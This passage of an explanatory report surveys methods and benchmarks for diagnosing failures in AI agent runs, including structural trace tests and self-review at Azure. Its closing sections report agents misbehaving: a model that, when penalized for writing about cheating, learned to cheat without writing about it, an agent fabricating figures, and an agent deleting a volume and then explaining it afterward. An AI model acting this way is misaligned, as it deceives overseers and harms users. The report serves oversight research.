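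*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models can find every error in a run and name its type. Its 148 runs are stored as OpenTelemetry traces and contain 841 labelled errors. About four fifths of the runs are web research, and the rest are software repairs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research runs and 5% on the software runs for identifying both the location and type of an error correctly.

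Length was part of the problem here too. Software runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process any of them.

### The best results of 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still do badly when they read the whole log at once. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that three recent models from Chinese developers named the right step in 15% to 18% of Who&When cases this way. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also finds that larger or more capable models are not consistently better at this task. *ReCast* (2026) reports that even when GPT-5.6 Luna went through the logs step by step, it scored only 16% to 32% across Who&When and a similar collection.

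Deng and colleagues get much more out of the same models by having them work out how the steps depend on each other:

1. The system links each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a tool request to its result, or a calculation to the number it relied on.
2. It marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information, and what later steps did with the result.
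4. A model compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared on two rankings. Step 12 retrieved the right table, step 16 compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 answered five instead of six. The links from step 19 lead back through step 16 to the correct table, so the mistake must be in the comparison.

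This method identified the right step in up to 52.7% of the Who&When runs and the right agent in up to 72.3%. It beat the seven alternatives on both measures with all three models, though Deng and colleagues developed the method and ran the comparison themselves.

Models do better on tests with planted errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor dataset of 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted mistakes. On 300 of its text runs, the same three models found the right step about 70% of the time by reading the whole log. An inserted mistake may stand out because the rest of the run was sound. A company that tests its examiner only on planted mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will find real ones.

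The largest improvement on TRAIL comes from Deepchecks, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Its system, described in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-5.4 to judge each model call and tool call separately, and adds checks on the run as a whole. It scored 61.6% on the research runs and 63.8% on the software runs for identifying an error's place and kind together. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read the whole run at once.

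The comparison is striking, but the measure makes the system look better than it is. It is the share of reported errors that match a labelled one, so missed errors don't lower the score. The labels are also flawed, as Madvil and colleagues document. In one run, an agent kept calling a tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in steps 4 and 5 and the model in steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same each time.

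*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an examiner that queries the record in small portions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat the better of two simpler examiners by 19 percentage points on the research runs, at two to three times the cost.

None of these figures measures how well an examiner would do on a company's own agent. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a program that picked out the faulty step in 82% of runs on kinds of task it had not seen before. On runs from unfamiliar agent programs, it was right in 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that a rule of always blaming the last step would have scored.

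The evidence for agents that handle cloud incidents is thin. Barke and colleagues' system generates checks from the tools' descriptions and the run so far, then gives a model the list of violations. It found the critical step in 82.5% of the Flash runs, and a model without those aids found it in 80.2%. Both figures are high mainly because the runs are short. Half had three steps or fewer, although each step covered about eight smaller ones. On customer service runs, which were typically 36 steps long, the system scored 42.7% and the unaided model 29.9%.

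An approximate answer may be enough for an engineer who is going to read the record anyway. The system in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the labelled step in 72.8% of cases. In those cases, an engineer would need to read about 11 steps of a 60-step run.

### Testing the record against fixed rules

Ordinary code can check a record for mistakes engineers already know about, which avoids much of this difficulty. Kohl and colleagues call such checks structural tests. In one of their examples, an agent that helps engineers find the causes of incidents on Amazon's cloud must call the tool that describes the system's architecture before it looks at logs and metrics. Many Amazon services give similar messages when they deny access or limit the number of requests, so an agent that starts from the error logs may suspect the wrong service.

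The test reads the tool calls from the trace and compares their order. In outline, with invented names:

```
require   first call to read_architecture  before  first call to search_logs
require   first call to read_architecture  before  first call to read_metrics
```

The check gives the same result every time for a given record and needs no judgement from a model. Engineers can run it automatically whenever they change the agent's instructions, and stop the release if the check fails.

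Engineers can also control what the agent sees during a test. In one of the researchers' examples, the tools return scripted results that simulate a network rule change cutting off one service from another, and the test checks whether the agent finds this cause. They can also replace the model with fixed replies to bring a conversation to a chosen point before the real model takes over.

The ticket agency could write a rule for the mistake in step 4, for example that the agent must not rule out a cause based on a reading more than two minutes old. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a run can obey every rule and still fail, as it might if the agent opens the architecture description but ignores it. A rule that requires steps in a strict order could also reject a good run that reached the answer by another route. Kohl and colleagues report that the tests made debugging faster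 and caught defects earlier, but they offer only their own observations and call for a larger study with measurements.

Automatically generated rules can cover more cases, but they may mislead the examiner. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the service behind it had a fault. Most of the rules that Barke and colleagues' system generated for this run concerned how the agent made the query, so the evidence pointed to the agent instead of the service.

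### Ten thousand investigations a week

By March 2026, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent was handling tens of thousands of investigations a week. Earlier, when it handled about ten thousand, its engineers could read only about fifty. sanchitmehta writes that the team's blind spots lay in the gap between those numbers. If a fault affects one investigation in a thousand, it occurs about ten times a week, but a random sample of fifty has little chance of including it:

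```
1 - 0.999^50  =  about 5%
```

The team improved its chances by reading the investigations with lower scores. But this may miss cases where the agent was wrong but sounded convincing enough to score well.

The team therefore had the agent examine its own errors. Each day, it searches the past 24 hours for failed calls to the language model, groups them, traces the largest groups to their causes in its own source code and proposes fixes. An engineer reviews each fix before it is applied. These errors fell by more than 80% over two weeks.

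The errors included timeouts, rate-limit refusals, and requests malformed by a bug. All of these leave an error message, and anyone can count whether they become rarer, so the result is believable even though Microsoft measured its own product. But it doesn't show that the agent can recognize its own wrong diagnoses, which leave no such message, and sanchitmehta reports no test of that.

The best argument for automated review is that it can cover every run, and its results can be useful across many runs even if it is often wrong about single ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all three methods correctly identified which agent made decisive mistakes most often across the hand-built system's runs, although they found the right step in fewer than one run in ten. That overall pattern may be enough for a team that wants to know which part of its agent to improve.

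The main objection is that the examiner may share the faults of the agent it examines. A model that took an old reading for a current one during an incident may do so again when it reviews the record. Suppose that the agent misdiagnoses 1,000 of its 10,000 investigations (the figures are invented). An examiner that independently misses 20% of wrong diagnoses would overlook 200. If it shares the misunderstanding behind half of them and misses all of those, it would overlook 600:

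```
500 shared                   500
500 others  x  20%      =    100
                             ---
overlooked                   600
```

Asking the same model repeatedly why an agent failed doesn't make its diagnosis reliable. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a test in which a model examined each run 40 times, and its most common answer was right in only 29.6% of cases. Taking the most common answer removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

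Diagnosing a failure with a different model from the one the agent ran on may help, though probably less than one might hope. GPT-4o did badly on Who&When, where many of the failed agents also ran on GPT-4o. But newer models from other developers also did badly when they read the logs in the same way, so sharing a model can't fully explain the poor results.

An agent's own account can also mislead an examiner. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. It never found them, and answered with figures that it attributed to "community recollections". When checking that step, the examiner marked the agent down but still wrote that it had "responsibly provided approximate values". When checking the whole run, it called the answer fabricated. The examiner ran on a newer model than the agent did, so the lenient comment can't be explained simply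 as a model favouring its own output.

It seems more useful to give the examiner facts that the agent didn't have. When GPT-4o went through the shorter Who&When runs step by step, it found the step that caused the failure in 25.5% of cases if it knew the correct answer to the original question, and in 15.3% if it didn't. For an incident, the equivalent would be what the engineers eventually repaired. People should also read a random sample of all investigations, including those with high scores, to find out what the examiner misses.

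### What an agent's stated reasons are worth

An agent's record may contain two kinds of explanation. The model writes some of its reasoning, like the sentence in step 4, before it acts. It may also write an explanation after the run if somebody asks for one.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because the model had that text in its context when it chose the action, so the text could have influenced the choice. It also shows what the agent claimed to believe before anyone knew the outcome. In the ticket agency's record, an engineer can see from step 4 that the agent misread the disk usage rather than ignoring it.

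Even so, an action doesn't always follow from the reasoning before it. In one of the TRAIL runs, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it produced only printed the task. Deshpande and colleagues could label this an error because the record held both the statement and the code.

A model's reasoning can also leave out what drove its choice. If researchers add a hint to a question, models often change their answer to follow the hint, then give reasons that don't mention it. Training can make this worse. When researchers penalized a model for writing openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Reasoning text is therefore good for finding problems, but if no bad motive appears in it, that is weak evidence that there was none.

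An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence. The model writes it with the outcome already in its context, in reply to a question that often suggests what the person expects to hear. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An engineer can check the record to see whether the agent looked up what the volume contained before deleting it. But the record can't show whether the agent made a guess at the time, or never considered the question and produced the word "guessed" only when its user demanded an explanation.

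Engineers can sometimes test an agent's stated reason for an action by replaying the step. If an agent says it restarted a service because of a failed trace, they can remove the trace from its input and rerun the step several times. If the agent restarts the service just as often, the trace was not needed for the decision. If the restarts stop, that is some evidence for the stated reason.
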